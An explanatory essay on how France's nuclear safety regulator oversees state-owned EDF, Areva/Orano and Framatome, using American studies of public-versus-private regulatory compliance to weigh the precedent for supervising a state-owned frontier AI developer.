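# Regulating firms the state owns: France's nuclear safety authority as a precedent for national AI projects

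## France's state-owned nuclear firms and their regulator

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, all of which are operated by Électricité de France (EDF). The state owns EDF outright. It also owns nine-tenths of Orano, which enriches uranium and reprocesses used fuel, and through EDF it controls Framatome, which designs and builds reactors. From 2006 to 2024 an independent public authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), supervised the safety of these firms' installations. Its successor, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), took over its duties on 1 January 2025.

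This arrangement raises the question of whether a public regulator can make a company do expensive things, or stop it from doing profitable ones, when the government that set up the regulator also owns the company and counts on its success. The same question would arise if a government came to own, fund or direct a frontier AI developer, meaning an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. France has faced this question in nuclear power for decades, and its regulator has left a long public record to judge by.

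### The firms

EDF began in 1946 as a public body and became a limited company in 2004. Its shares traded in Paris from 21 November 2005 to 8 June 2023, according to EDF's history of its legal form. The flotation raised €6.35 billion in new capital, but the state kept control. The law required it to hold at least 70% of the company, and the President of the Republic continued to appoint its head by decree. EDF's *Document de Référence* for 2006, a yearly filing for investors, lists eighteen directors, six of them named by the government to represent the state. Those six included the director of the national budget, the secretary-general of the foreign ministry and the official in charge of energy markets at the economics ministry. The state also had a large financial stake in EDF, worth nearly €88 billion at the end of 2006, when the company's market value was €100.6 billion. EDF paid €1.44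 billion in dividends that year.

The atomic energy commission (Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, or CEA) is the state's nuclear research body. It does basic research, runs test reactors and laboratories that the industry needs, and prepares future reactor designs. For a long time it also owned most of the company that became Areva, because a 1983 decree required it to keep more than half the capital.

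Areva was formed in September 2001, when shareholders in Cogema, a fuel company, and Framatome, a reactor builder, exchanged their holdings for shares in a new group. Its business ranged from uranium mining through reactor design to the reprocessing of used fuel. *Avenir de la filière française du nucléaire civil* (Roussely, 2010), a report for the President on the future of the industry, described EDF as Areva's main customer and Areva as EDF's main supplier. EDF accounted for nearly a quarter of Areva's revenue, according to Areva's reference document for 2011. The state controlled both companies, and in 2006 Bruno Bézard, the head of the agency that manages the state's shareholdings, was on both boards.

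In 2011 Areva wrote off €1.46 billion on uranium mines it had acquired by buying a company named UraMin, and took a further €220 million loss on Olkiluoto 3, a reactor it was building in Finland. Customers had cancelled €464 million of orders since the Fukushima accident in March. The state eventually decided to split the group, sell the reactor business to EDF and put new capital into what remained.

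European Union law restricts state aid to companies, so the plan needed the European Commission's approval. On 10 January 2017, the Commission allowed the state to contribute up to €4.5 billion of a €5 billion total (Areva, 2017). The approval had two conditions: a separate merger clearance for EDF's purchase, and a favourable finding by the ASN on the reactor vessel of Flamanville 3, which EDF was building in Normandy. Parts of the vessel's steel contained too much carbon. Under the European Commission's decision, the aid could also go ahead without the ASN's finding if EDF, as buyer, dropped its own requirement about the vessel. Even so, the state's rescue of a company it owned now depended partly on a technical judgement by the safety regulator.

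According to the European Commission, the state advanced Areva €3.3 billion in February 2017, before that judgement, to keep the group solvent. According to the chronology in Areva's *2017, a pivotal year*, the ASN's draft opinion of 28 June lifted the remaining condition. In July the state put €2 billion into Areva's parent company and €2.5 billion into a new fuel company, mostly by converting the February advances into shares.

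On 31 December 2017, EDF bought 75.5% of the reactor business, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan bought 19.5%, and the French engineering firm Assystem bought 5% (Framatome, 2018). Four days later the business returned to its old name, Framatome. It designs reactors, makes their heavy components and fuel assemblies, and services operating plants, so EDF now controls the company that supplies much of its equipment.

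The fuel company became Orano, which converts and enriches uranium, reprocesses used fuel at La Hague and makes new fuel from the recovered plutonium. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* lists the state as owner of 90.33%, with two Japanese companies holding almost all the rest. Orano remains tied to EDF after the break-up through an agreement to treat and recycle EDF's used fuel until 2040.

The table below shows the state's share of these companies at the main turning points. The middle figure for EDF comes from its *Document de référence 2010*, and the 2017 figure for Areva comes from its shareholder page, *Capital structure*. The totals for Areva combine the state's direct shares with those of the CEA.

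| Company | Date | State's share of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| EDF | January 2007, after the part-flotation | 87.3% |
| EDF | End of 2010 | 84.48% |
| EDF | Since 8 June 2023, after full nationalisation | 100% |
| Areva | End of 2010 | 83.23% (CEA 73.03%, state 10.20%) |
| Areva | 12 July 2017, during the rescue | 92.22% (CEA 25.17%, state 67.05%) |
| Orano | End of 2025 | 90.33% |

Private investors held less than a fifth of EDF and less than a fifth of Areva at each of these dates. The ASN therefore never supervised either firm while it was private in any meaningful sense, so the French record has no earlier period of private ownership to compare with when measuring the effect of state ownership.

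### What the state wants from them

The French state has several interests in its nuclear firms beyond their value as an investment, and different officials look after each one.

The shareholding agency represents the state as a shareholder, proposing the state's decisions and carrying them out. With holdings of this size, the state can decide any ordinary vote at a general meeting. In 2006 EDF also needed the state's prior approval for some acquisitions.

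The state also funds these firms, although headline sums can overstate its contribution. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, Areva raised more than €6.3 billion around 2010 "with the support of the State", but most of it came from selling subsidiaries and shareholdings. Only €900 million was new share capital, and Kuwait's sovereign fund provided €600 million of that. In 2017, by contrast, the state paid €4.5 billion to keep the group in business.

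Roussely wrote his report after France had lost a large contract to export reactors to the United Arab Emirates, and he blamed the loss largely on poor organisation on the French side. He proposed a tighter industry built around "national champions", firms whose success a government treats as a national interest. EDF would lead an "Équipe France" abroad, and a full energy ministry or a secretariat attached to the presidency would coordinate policy at home. Roussely was a former head of EDF, which may help explain why the report gives it the leading role. But the President had commissioned the report, and its premise that the state should help to sell French reactors was not controversial in Paris.

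The energy ministry's main concern is supply. The energy minister adopts a multi-year programme of investment in power generation, with targets for each source of energy. The government also regulates some of the prices that EDF may charge. The head of the ministry's energy and climate directorate also attended meetings of Areva's supervisory board as government commissioner. When the state bought out EDF's last private shareholders in 2023, it justified the purchase more by policy than by profit. The Local's *Shares of renationalised French power firm EDF delisted* (2023) reported that the aim was to revive the nuclear sector and cut the economy's carbon emissions, and EDF wrote of "the fully sovereign nature of nuclear energy production activities".

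Finally, the state makes the safety law. Parliament passes the statutes, and the minister responsible for nuclear safety, a role legally distinct from the energy minister's, sets the general rules for nuclear installations on the regulator's advice. An order of February 2012, for instance, requires every operator (the company licensed to run an installation) to have a management system that takes safety into account in all decisions about the installation.

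An order to shut down several reactors would therefore affect the state in most of these roles at once. The state would lose income as an owner, have less power to supply and find its reactors harder to sell abroad, even though its safety law was working as intended.

### The regulator and its experts

Until 2006, French reactor inspectors worked in a government directorate that answered to the ministers for health, the environment and industry (World Nuclear News, *France's new safety authority begins work*, 2007). A law of 13 June 2006 turned the directorate into an independent authority, the ASN, led by five commissioners who take no instructions from the government. The law changed the regulator's legal standing much more than its personnel, since the directorate's head, André-Claude Lacoste, became the ASN's first chairman.

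The ASN had about 520 staff towards the end of its existence, 329 of them inspectors, and carried out 1,868 inspections in 2022. Besides reactors, it oversaw fuel plants, the transport of radioactive material, and hospitals and laboratories that use radiation. It relied on a separate public body, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), for much of its technical analysis. IRSN engineers checked the operators' safety cases and advised the ASN on them. The budget for this work was €85.1 million in 2023, compared with €71.6 million for the ASN itself. A 2024 law merged the two bodies to form the ASNR.

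A plant's operator has primary responsibility for its safety. The regulator sets technical requirements, grants or refuses authorisations, carries out inspections and, if necessary, imposes penalties. It routinely uses these powers on state firms. For example, the ASNR's report on 2025 records that it gave Orano formal notice, a binding demand to comply, over some old transfer ducts that should have gone out of use in 2024. This was real coercion of a company that is 90% state-owned, though the matter was probably too minor to worry any minister. Decisions are harder when a whole reactor, or much of the fleet, depends on them.

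Some people in French public life have seen the regulator as part of the industry. Roussely's survey of the nuclear sector names the ASN and the IRSN, along with the CEA, among the sector's "important actors".

### Who decides over the life of a reactor

Ministers decide whether France should have another reactor at a given place. The operator applies for permission to create the installation, the regulator (the ASNR) examines the application and gives ministers its opinion, and the government grants permission by decree. The ASNR says that it examines every application for an individual authorisation and grants most of them itself, but that the major ones, including permission to create or dismantle an installation, are outside its power.

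During construction, the regulator makes most of the decisions. It issues technical requirements and inspects the building site and the manufacture of the large components. The minister mainly sets the general rules for pressure equipment, which includes the steel vessel around the reactor core.

Commissioning comes next, when the operator asks to load fuel and start the reactor. Only the regulator, not the government, can authorise this. By then the state-owned firm has spent almost all of the construction money, electricity planners are expecting the output, and foreign customers may be watching. The regulator therefore makes its most important decision about a new reactor when the state has the most to lose from a refusal.

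A French reactor's licence normally has no expiry date, but the operator must carry out a full safety review every ten years, checking that the plant still matches its design and comparing it with more recent standards. The regulator examines the results and sets conditions for continued operation, which can require large and costly modifications. Government policy influences how long reactors run but doesn't decide it. Roussely urged the state to support running the existing plants for 60 years, but each reactor would still need a review every decade and have to meet the regulator's conditions.

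An operator may decide to retire a reactor for its own reasons. According to the ASN's annual report for 2024, the minister responsible for nuclear safety can also suspend the operation of an installation that presents serious risks, on the regulator's advice. The regulator can itself take urgent measures in such cases. The government authorises dismantling by decree after the regulator has examined the operator's plan.

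## Why state ownership might weaken safety regulation

Most theories of regulation assume a private company that wants to make money. The company weighs the cost of obeying a rule against the risk of punishment, so a large enough penalty makes it comply. This model fits EDF and Orano badly, because the state would ultimately bear most of the cost of any fine on them and ministers have their own reasons to want the reactors running. Since the 1970s, a few American political scientists have studied what changes when the government owns the body being regulated. They mostly conclude that regulation works less well, but their evidence comes largely from town waterworks, local power plants and public hospitals, which are very different from EDF.

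### An early doubt

Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the government regulate itself?*, were pessimistic about policies that can succeed only if one government agency changes the behaviour of another. The managers of a public agency pursue several vague aims at once, so a regulator can't simply threaten their profits. When a regulator presses an agency, the agency can also ask its allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups for an exemption, which is easy to seek and often granted. They concluded: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." On this view, people who want more regulation may have to leave the day-to-day running of industry in private hands.

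The best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body that produces electricity. It resisted two environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act, that stood in the way of its planned Tellico Dam. After losing a series of administrative disputes and court cases, it obtained an exemption for the dam through legislation. A 1985 case study by the political scientist Robert Durant found that the TVA had also resisted the clean air and clean water laws, but Durant was more optimistic than Wilson and Rachal about how such conflicts end.

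The TVA resembles EDF more than most American public bodies do, since it is a large electricity producer that matters to national politicians. The Tellico case also shows that a legislature can get around a regulator by changing the law, without anyone having to corrupt or overrule the regulator. Still, exempting a dam from a law on rare species is politically much easier than exempting a reactor from a law on nuclear safety.

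### The costs on each side

Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), turned these observations into a model. In it, a regulator oversees either a private firm or a public agency. Firms and agencies supply the same product under the same rules, and both try to keep their costs down while they continue producing. The regulator wants them to follow the rules, at the lowest cost to itself. The model also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation, which is optimistic for anything as complicated as a reactor.

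A regulated body complies if the burden of complying is smaller than what it expects to lose by breaking the rule. Part of that burden is direct spending, such as on new equipment and the staff to run it, and is the same for everyone. The rest is the difficulty of raising the money. A private firm in a competitive market can raise its prices because its rivals face the same rule, and a private monopoly can usually recover the cost through a formal procedure before a price regulator. A public manager has to win political support for higher charges or more investment, which makes the overall burden greater for a public agency.

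The expected cost of a violation depends on the chance of a penalty, its size, and any further losses that follow. Konisky and Teodoro assume that penalties are the same size for firms and agencies, but they expect agencies to be penalized less often and to win more often when they appeal to courts or legislators. A private firm may also lose customers and share value after a violation, and these losses sometimes exceed the penalty. Agencies have less to lose in these ways. Because violations therefore cost agencies less, Konisky and Teodoro's first hypothesis is that public agencies commit more violations than private firms.

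A regulator punishes a violation if tolerating it would be worse than penalising it. Tolerating it lets the policy fail, and the resulting harm doesn't depend on who owns the plant. The drawbacks of penalising it include the effort involved and the risk of losing an appeal, which would waste that effort and leave the violation in place. This risk is greater when the violator is a public agency. The regulator may also depend on the agency for an essential service, and its officials may sympathise with fellow public servants. Konisky and Teodoro's second hypothesis is therefore that regulators impose severe punishments less often on public agencies that break the rules than on private firms that do.

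| Cost in the model | What it includes | For a public agency, compared with a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Equipment and running costs, plus the difficulty of raising the money | Higher |
| Violating | Risk and size of a penalty, chance of overturning it, lost customers and share value | Lower |
| Tolerating a violation (regulator) | Harm from the failure of the policy | The same |
| Penalising a violation (regulator) | Effort, plus the risk of losing on appeal | Higher |

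EDF only partly matches the public agency in this model. It is a company with paying customers, and until 2023 it had traded shares whose price could fall after bad news. But the government regulates some of its prices, so paying for a large upgrade can become a political question, much as the model assumes. EDF also has better access to ministers than any town waterworks. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, a reference work for regulators, adds that a government's promise to keep out of a utility's affairs is less credible when the government owns the utility.

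The usual punishments also lose some of their force. Even a large fine on a wholly state-owned company mostly moves money from one public account to another. Closing the company is hardly a credible threat if nobody else can do its work. *Environmental Regulation*, a short policy brief (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), gives the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put out of business for breaking environmental rules. France could not do without EDF either. But the ASNR doesn't have to threaten EDF's existence. It can refuse to let a single reactor start, and the state then loses electricity that it can't recover by moving money between accounts.

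### Firms that expect a rescue

The economist János Kornai described a related problem, the "soft budget constraint", which a firm has when it expects someone, usually the state, to cover its losses. Economists first associated the idea with socialist factories, but Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, note that it is also widely used to study market economies. Even a firm that has never received a subsidy may take careless risks if its managers feel sure of a rescue. A fine or a long shutdown will worry them less than it would worry managers whose firm could go bankrupt.

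In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev offers a reason why governments keep rescuing failing state companies. The officials who supervise them prefer to gamble on a recovery, because selling would mean recognising the loss and so admitting their own failure. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* links government managers' weak incentives to their lack of control rights and to the softer budgets that go with it.

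Events like the 2017 rescue of Areva create these expectations. Areva's losses were commercial, however, and did not come from a regulator's penalties. The rescue is good evidence that a large French nuclear firm can count on the state, but we can learn little from it about whether Areva took less care over safety as a result.

Kornai's idea is in some tension with the model above. Konisky and Teodoro describe public managers who struggle to raise money, while Kornai describes managers who know that money will come. Both descriptions can be true of the same firm if its government is reluctant to spend before trouble and generous after it. That would be bad for safety, since the firm could pay for repairs more easily than for precautions. But a soft budget could also help the regulator. A firm that doesn't fear losses has less reason to fight an expensive safety order, provided that the state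 will pay for the work. The effect on safety therefore depends on what the state is willing to pay for, which the theory doesn't specify.

### What American records show

Before 2015, research on governments regulating governments consisted almost entirely of case studies, along with some crude figures. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) reported that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the US Clean Water Act were public. It also called the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, which sovereign immunity long shielded from ordinary penalties, the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Neither finding separates the effect of ownership from that of other differences between public and private facilities.

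Konisky and Teodoro tried to do that with EPA records under two laws. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. They also examined 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. They chose these industries because public and private facilities in them do much the same work, unlike a town incinerator and a company's aluminium smelter.

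They then used regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For the plants and hospitals, they controlled for the type of facility, whether it was a major source of air pollution, its violations in the previous year, and earlier inspections and sanctions. For the water utilities, they controlled for size, age, earlier violations and enforcement, water source, and whether the utility bought its water from a wholesaler. All the estimates also controlled for the state, the year, and the county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. The analysis of penalties covered only facilities that had broken the rules in the same year.

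| Outcome | Difference for publicly owned facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals: any breach of the air law in a year | About 1 percentage point higher (9% above the average) | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals: high-priority violation | About 1 percentage point higher (20% above the average) | Yes |
| Water utilities: health violations per year | 0.02 higher (14% above the average) | Yes |
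| Water utilities: monitoring violations per year | 0.18 higher (29% above the average) | Yes |
| Air law violators: any punitive measure | About 1% less likely | No |
| Air law violators: financial penalty | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water law violators: formal enforcement | About 3% less likely | No |

These percentages reflect small absolute differences. In a typical year about 11% of the plants and hospitals were in breach of the air law and about 5% had a high-priority violation, meaning a failure, often a persistent one, to meet the law's core requirements. From those starting points, a rise of one percentage point is an increase of 9% and 20% respectively. Still, all four results on violations are in the same direction. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to cover every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still had more violations,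 but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group.

The evidence on penalties is much weaker. Only the result on fines is statistically significant. The estimated effect on punitive measures in general is practically zero, and the result for water utilities could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover almost every facility, so the differences are real and not accidents of sampling. This is fair as a description of American water utilities between 2010 and 2013, but it doesn't help much in judging whether public ownership would make regulators lenient elsewhere.

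Konisky and Teodoro also broke the results down by level of government. For water, federal, state, local and tribal owners all had more violations than private ones. For air, this did not hold for tribal facilities, or for state facilities on the broader measure of violations. The results on penalties varied more between levels of government under both laws. They attribute this to small numbers, which is plausible because the data include only 15 federal power plants and 23 state ones. The study therefore provides very little evidence about a national government regulating a large national enterprise.

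### Later studies

Researchers have since returned to the water data several times. A 2018 study of 17,900 community water systems found that private ownership was "significantly associated with higher compliance", according to *Is your facility's drinking water safe?* (Crandall 2018). A trade association of private water companies promoted the study and has an obvious interest in the result, but the study appeared in a leading scientific journal.

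*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) covers a much larger set of 317,587 water systems, with records from 1988 to 2017. Publicly owned systems exceeded the limits on contaminants more often than private systems, and more often failed to treat water as the rules required. But they committed fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Konisky and Teodoro had found the opposite, and monitoring violations had shown the largest effect of ownership in their water data. They had also called monitoring the better test of ownership, because a missed water sample is usually the management's fault, while a contaminated source may not be.

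The choice of systems may explain part of this pattern, since Fu and colleagues included very small ones, such as restaurants and petrol stations with their own supply. It can't explain all of it, because the pattern also appeared when they looked only at community water systems. They suggest that some private operators skip tests to avoid discovering an expensive problem. In the database's comments, they found many private systems that had missed a required sample and never sent it in later. If they are right, private systems' better record on contamination is partly a result of missed tests, and they decline to conclude that public water is less safe.

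All these comparisons are also weakened by the possibility that public and private facilities differ from the start, since governments sometimes end up running services that nobody else wants. To address this, *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) compares municipal water systems in four states that were sold to private companies with similar systems that stayed public, following both over time. The sold systems went on to have about 1.4 fewer violations. An index of regulated contaminants in their water fell by 20%, and an index of the most immediately dangerous ones fell by 30%. Lenient enforcement can't explain the drop in contaminants, because those figures come from water samples, not recorded violations.

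This is the best evidence that ownership itself makes a difference, although it doesn't show why. Private water companies are often much bigger than the towns they buy from and can call on more experts. Price controls also let the owners of the companies in the sample earn a return on the capital they invested, which may have encouraged spending on equipment. Neither mechanism involves a regulator going easy on a fellow public body, and neither would give a private owner much advantage over EDF, which is already large and expert.

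The EPA's database also contained inaccurate ownership information, according to *Private Water Utilities*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The EPA had not defined the ownership types for the states that supply the data, and it did not check what they sent. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference between public and private systems, but the errors may not be random. Sorensen Montoya avoided part of this problem by collecting the sale records by hand.

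Privatisation is one possible response to these findings, but Konisky warned against treating it as the obvious one. In *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Indiana University's announcement of the 2015 study, he said that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. The policy brief by Teodoro and Konisky also lists subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership in the regulated agencies, and changes to the regulator's incentives. France bought out EDF's last private shareholders, so only these other remedies are relevant to its reactors.

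### From waterworks to reactors

Most of the public bodies in the American study were very different from EDF, so the results don't apply to it directly. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. A small town that breaks a water rule may lack money and engineers. EDF has plenty of engineers, and its advantages over a regulator are political weight and technical knowledge. The cost of raising money is probably a smaller problem for EDF than for the town, and EDF probably has a considerably better chance of appealing successfully to politicians.

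The French case also differs because the ASNR and EDF are both national bodies, and the same government has an interest in both. State agencies do much of the day-to-day enforcement of both American laws, so a typical case might involve a state official and a town. The TVA's disputes with federal regulators are closer to the French case, but the evidence on them is still limited to a handful of case studies.

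The violations are also mostly routine. A missed water sample does little harm by itself, so a regulator could let it pass if punishing it became even slightly harder. Tolerating a serious reactor defect could do enormous harm, which in the model should make the regulator act whoever the owner is. But acting also becomes harder, because the regulator may have to stop one or more reactors that the country needs for electricity. The model doesn't establish whether the possible harm or the difficulty of acting grows faster, and that is the main question for a nuclear regulator.

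Finally, the model is about punishing violations, while much of nuclear regulation consists of permission in advance. EDF can't load fuel into a new reactor until the regulator agrees. If the regulator has doubts and does nothing, the reactor stays off. The operator therefore has to make its case, and the regulator needs less courage than it would to begin a prosecution. The advantage is smaller for reactors that are already running, since they usually keep running if the regulator does nothing.

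### The case for a state owner

Some economic theory supports the opposite view, that a state owner is better for safety. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), asked when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a contractor. They argued that a private provider has stronger incentives than a government employee both to improve the service and to cut its cost. The incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, because no contract can specify every aspect of quality and the provider ignores damage to the aspects left out. They applied the model to prisons, but much of nuclear safety is also hard to specify in a contract. An inspector can more easily check whether a pump was serviced on time than whether it was serviced carefully.

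The state also has more to lose from an accident. A private company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, whereas the state would have to pay for evacuation, medical care and contaminated land, and would face angry voters. Fu and colleagues make a milder version of this argument about water, suggesting that a public utility may be especially sensitive to health threats because they lead to public protest. In France, a serious accident might also turn the public against all the state's other reactors.

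One good reply is that profit can favour safety too. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so in a competitive market its owner loses large profits whenever a safety incident shuts it down, according to a research summary from LSE (2014). *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that American reactors became safer after utilities sold them to independent power producers, although *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. This incentive works best against common faults that stop production. It helps less with very rare accidents, and it gives any owner, public or private, a reason to resist a precautionary shutdown.

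The other reply is that individual ministers and managers make the state's decisions. A minister who delays an expensive repair will probably have left office before anything goes wrong, while a power shortage this winter would do immediate political damage. Managers of public firms may likewise favour choices that bring benefits while they are still in the job, a tendency that Fu and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. So the state's large stake in avoiding an accident may only weakly influence the people who decide.

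The results on water monitoring nevertheless give some support to the case for public ownership. If public operators are less inclined to skip tests that might reveal problems, this could matter more in nuclear power than a somewhat higher number of recorded violations, because the regulator relies heavily on what the operator measures and reports. However, Konisky and Teodoro found the reverse among larger water utilities, and none of this evidence comes from reactors.

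## What independence means for a regulator of state firms

A safety regulator needs independence from both the companies it inspects and the government. The economist Lévêque (2013) argues for both in *La sûreté nucléaire*. Governments have many aims, which change over time, and some, such as keeping electricity cheap or exporting nuclear equipment, conflict with safety. A regulator that takes orders from ministers has to serve those aims too. Lévêque considers independence from industry even more important, because a regulator that acts in the companies' interest leaves safety at roughly the level they would have chosen for themselves.

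Lévêque's main example is Japan, where the regulator was independent of neither the companies nor the government. Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry, and most of its staff came from there. Senior ministry officials later took well-paid jobs at the electricity companies. In 2000 an engineer from General Electric told the authorities that TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had falsified safety records. The engineer got no reply for two years, and the ministry's only reaction was to give TEPCO the engineer's name. The companies were influencing their regulator partly through the government.

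A private firm that wants to influence its regulator through ministers first has to win them over. EDF doesn't have to, because the state owns it, collects its dividends and names its head. An instruction from a minister to the regulator might therefore also be an instruction from EDF's owner, and a regulator that can't refuse the minister can't be fully independent of EDF either.

André-Claude Lacoste, the ASN's first chairman, told deputies that the regulator had long been independent of the operators and had become independent of the government in 2006, according to the minutes of an Assemblée nationale committee hearing (*Compte rendu n° 41*, 2011). The claim about the operators is only partly convincing. Before 2006 the inspectors may well have stood up to EDF's engineers, but they answered to ministers in the government that owned EDF, and no law protected them if those ministers objected.

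### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is a regulator's legal protection from instruction and dismissal. Practical independence is its ability to decide against the wishes of the firm or the government. A regulator with strong legal protection may still give way because it lacks the staff to challenge the operator's calculations, or because it fears being blamed for power cuts. An official with no legal protection, on the other hand, may have so much personal authority that no minister dares to interfere. Anyone can check formal independence in the statute, but evidence of practical independence has to come from the regulator's decisions, especially expensive ones.

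Lacoste gave the deputies an example of such a decision. Some years earlier, the regulator had learned that certain filters in EDF's reactors might clog. After a serious leak, these filters would have to let water back into the cooling system. This was a generic defect, a fault that many reactors are likely to share because they have the same design. Only Westinghouse and Areva were ready to do the repairs, so the regulator made EDF bring in a third company, Mitsubishi. But it let the reactors keep running during the repairs, which took five to seven years. In Lacoste's account, the regulator itself weighed the fault against the country's need for electricity. That may have been the right decision, and the decree on licensing procedures does call for the lowest risk achievable "in economically acceptable conditions". But a regulator that takes no instructions from the government can still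 share its worries about supply.

Impartiality is different from independence and means having no stake in the outcome and no prejudice about it. A commissioner who spent thirty years designing reactors could be safe from every kind of pressure and still trust reactor designers too readily. The regulator has not always distinguished the two. In its annual report for 2009, the ASN (2010) listed the ban on government instructions under "impartiality" and put only full-time work and non-renewable terms under "independence".

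Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who found that electricity was no cheaper in American states where a regulator set the price than in states where the companies did. Legal independence from ministers doesn't prevent capture, which can work through information and career prospects without anyone giving an order. Lévêque argues that strong powers are useless unless the regulator wants to use them, so somebody has to oversee the regulator. That oversight limits the regulator's independence, and ministers are a poor choice to provide it if the government owns the operator.

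### What the 2006 law guarantees

France did not make its nuclear safety regulator formally independent until 2006. *Sûreté nucléaire et ordre juridique régulatoire* (Bringuier, 2007) reports that an earlier report to the prime minister had proposed an independent regulator, but the government dropped the idea after the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser and the highest administrative court, objected. The Conseil reasoned that the state can't delegate its police powers, meaning its powers to restrict activities to protect the public. The President revived the proposal in January 2006 and Parliament adopted it that June.

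Under the resulting law, *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2006), the President of the Republic chooses three of the ASN's five commissioners, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of Parliament choose one each. Commissioners serve for six years and can't be reappointed unless they have served two years or less. A commissioner therefore has no reason to please whoever might have offered a second term. The law also staggered the first appointments, so that one of the President's three seats falls vacant every two years. A President who serves five years fills two or three of these seats, and for part of that time some of the commissioners are a predecessor's choices.

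Even so, the President appoints three of the authority's five members, enough for both a majority and a quorum. The chair has the casting vote in a tie. The President also appoints the head of EDF.

A 2010 law gave parliamentary committees a vote on the nominee for chair, but they can block the appointment only if three-fifths of the votes cast in the two houses' committees are against it. In October 2024 the nominee was Pierre-Marie Abadie, who then ran Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2024). Andra is a public body whose disposal sites the regulator inspects, and in 2011 Lacoste described it as partly a nuclear operator. Abadie became the first head of the ASNR.

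*Amendement n° 188* (Cochet, Billard and Mamère, 2006), proposed during the debates on the law, would have required commissioners to have held no responsible post in the nuclear industry for at least two years. The final law has no such rule. Instead, it makes commissioners declare their interests from the previous five years and forbids them to keep any that could affect their independence. It isn't clear that the amendment would have excluded the head of a public waste agency, and a strict rule would significantly reduce the choice of commissioners in a country where so many nuclear experts have worked for EDF, Areva or the CEA.

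Commissioners work full time and can hold no other job or elected post. They may not take instructions from the government or "any other person or institution", which includes EDF. They must also keep their votes secret. This protects a commissioner who votes against the President's wishes, but it also keeps the public from learning whether the President's appointees vote together.

The rules on removal are weaker. The commissioners can remove a colleague by majority vote for a serious breach of duty, and they formally record resignations and cases of incapacity. But the President can also dismiss a commissioner for a serious breach without the others' agreement, and the law doesn't define "serious". The President still had this power in 2024, according to the ASN's last annual report. Using it after an unwelcome decision on a reactor would cause a scandal and probably a court case, so such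 a dismissal is unlikely.

The ASN had to send a yearly report to Parliament, the government and the President, and parliamentary committees could call its chair to account. It also had to publish the commissioners' opinions and decisions, so the public could see when ministers went against its advice. Abadie told members of Parliament in 2025 that their scrutiny "guarantees the independence" of the new authority (Assemblée nationale). Lévêque's reason for giving this task to a legislature is that nuclear safety is a long-term matter and governments tend to think in the short term. In France, however, the majority in the Assemblée nationale has usually supported the government, so Parliament is only a partial counterweight.

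The guarantees of independence are weakest on funding. The law let the ASN propose a budget to the government, which was free to ask Parliament for less. Once Parliament had voted the funds, the chair controlled the spending. The chair also assessed a tax on nuclear installations for the state, but the law did not reserve the proceeds for the regulator. In early 2025, when Parliament had still not passed a national budget, its technology assessment office asked Abadie how the new authority would manage.

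The state can instead charge the operators. Around 2010 it decided to cut €30 million from its grant to the IRSN, which supplied the ASN's technical advice, and replaced the money with a compulsory contribution from operators. Lacoste approved of this method, which the United States also uses, provided that the arrangements were transparent. A contribution fixed by law is probably harder to cut quietly than a yearly grant. But it protects a regulator from its government less well in France than in the United States, because the French government also owns the main contributors.

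### What stayed with ministers

The 2006 law left much authority with the government and excluded defence sites, which have their own regulator. The table shows how the law, as Parliament passed it, divided the main decisions on civil installations.

| Decision | Who decides | The ASN's part |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to create an installation | Government, by decree | Gives an opinion |
| General safety rules | Ministers | Gives an opinion |
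| Detailed technical regulations | ASN, with ministers' approval | Writes them |
| Permission to start up | ASN | Decides |
| Suspension for serious risks | Ministers | Gives an opinion, except in emergencies |
| Temporary suspension for serious and imminent risks | ASN | Decides and informs ministers |
| Sanctions for ignoring a formal notice | ASN, unless ministers object | Decides |
| Permanent closure because of uncontrollable risks | Government, by decree | Gives an opinion |

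Some of the ministers' rights of approval are easy to defend. Whether France should have another reactor and how much risk the public should bear are political questions, and voters can remove a government but not a commissioner. The Conseil d'État's earlier objection may also help explain why ministers kept so many of these rights.

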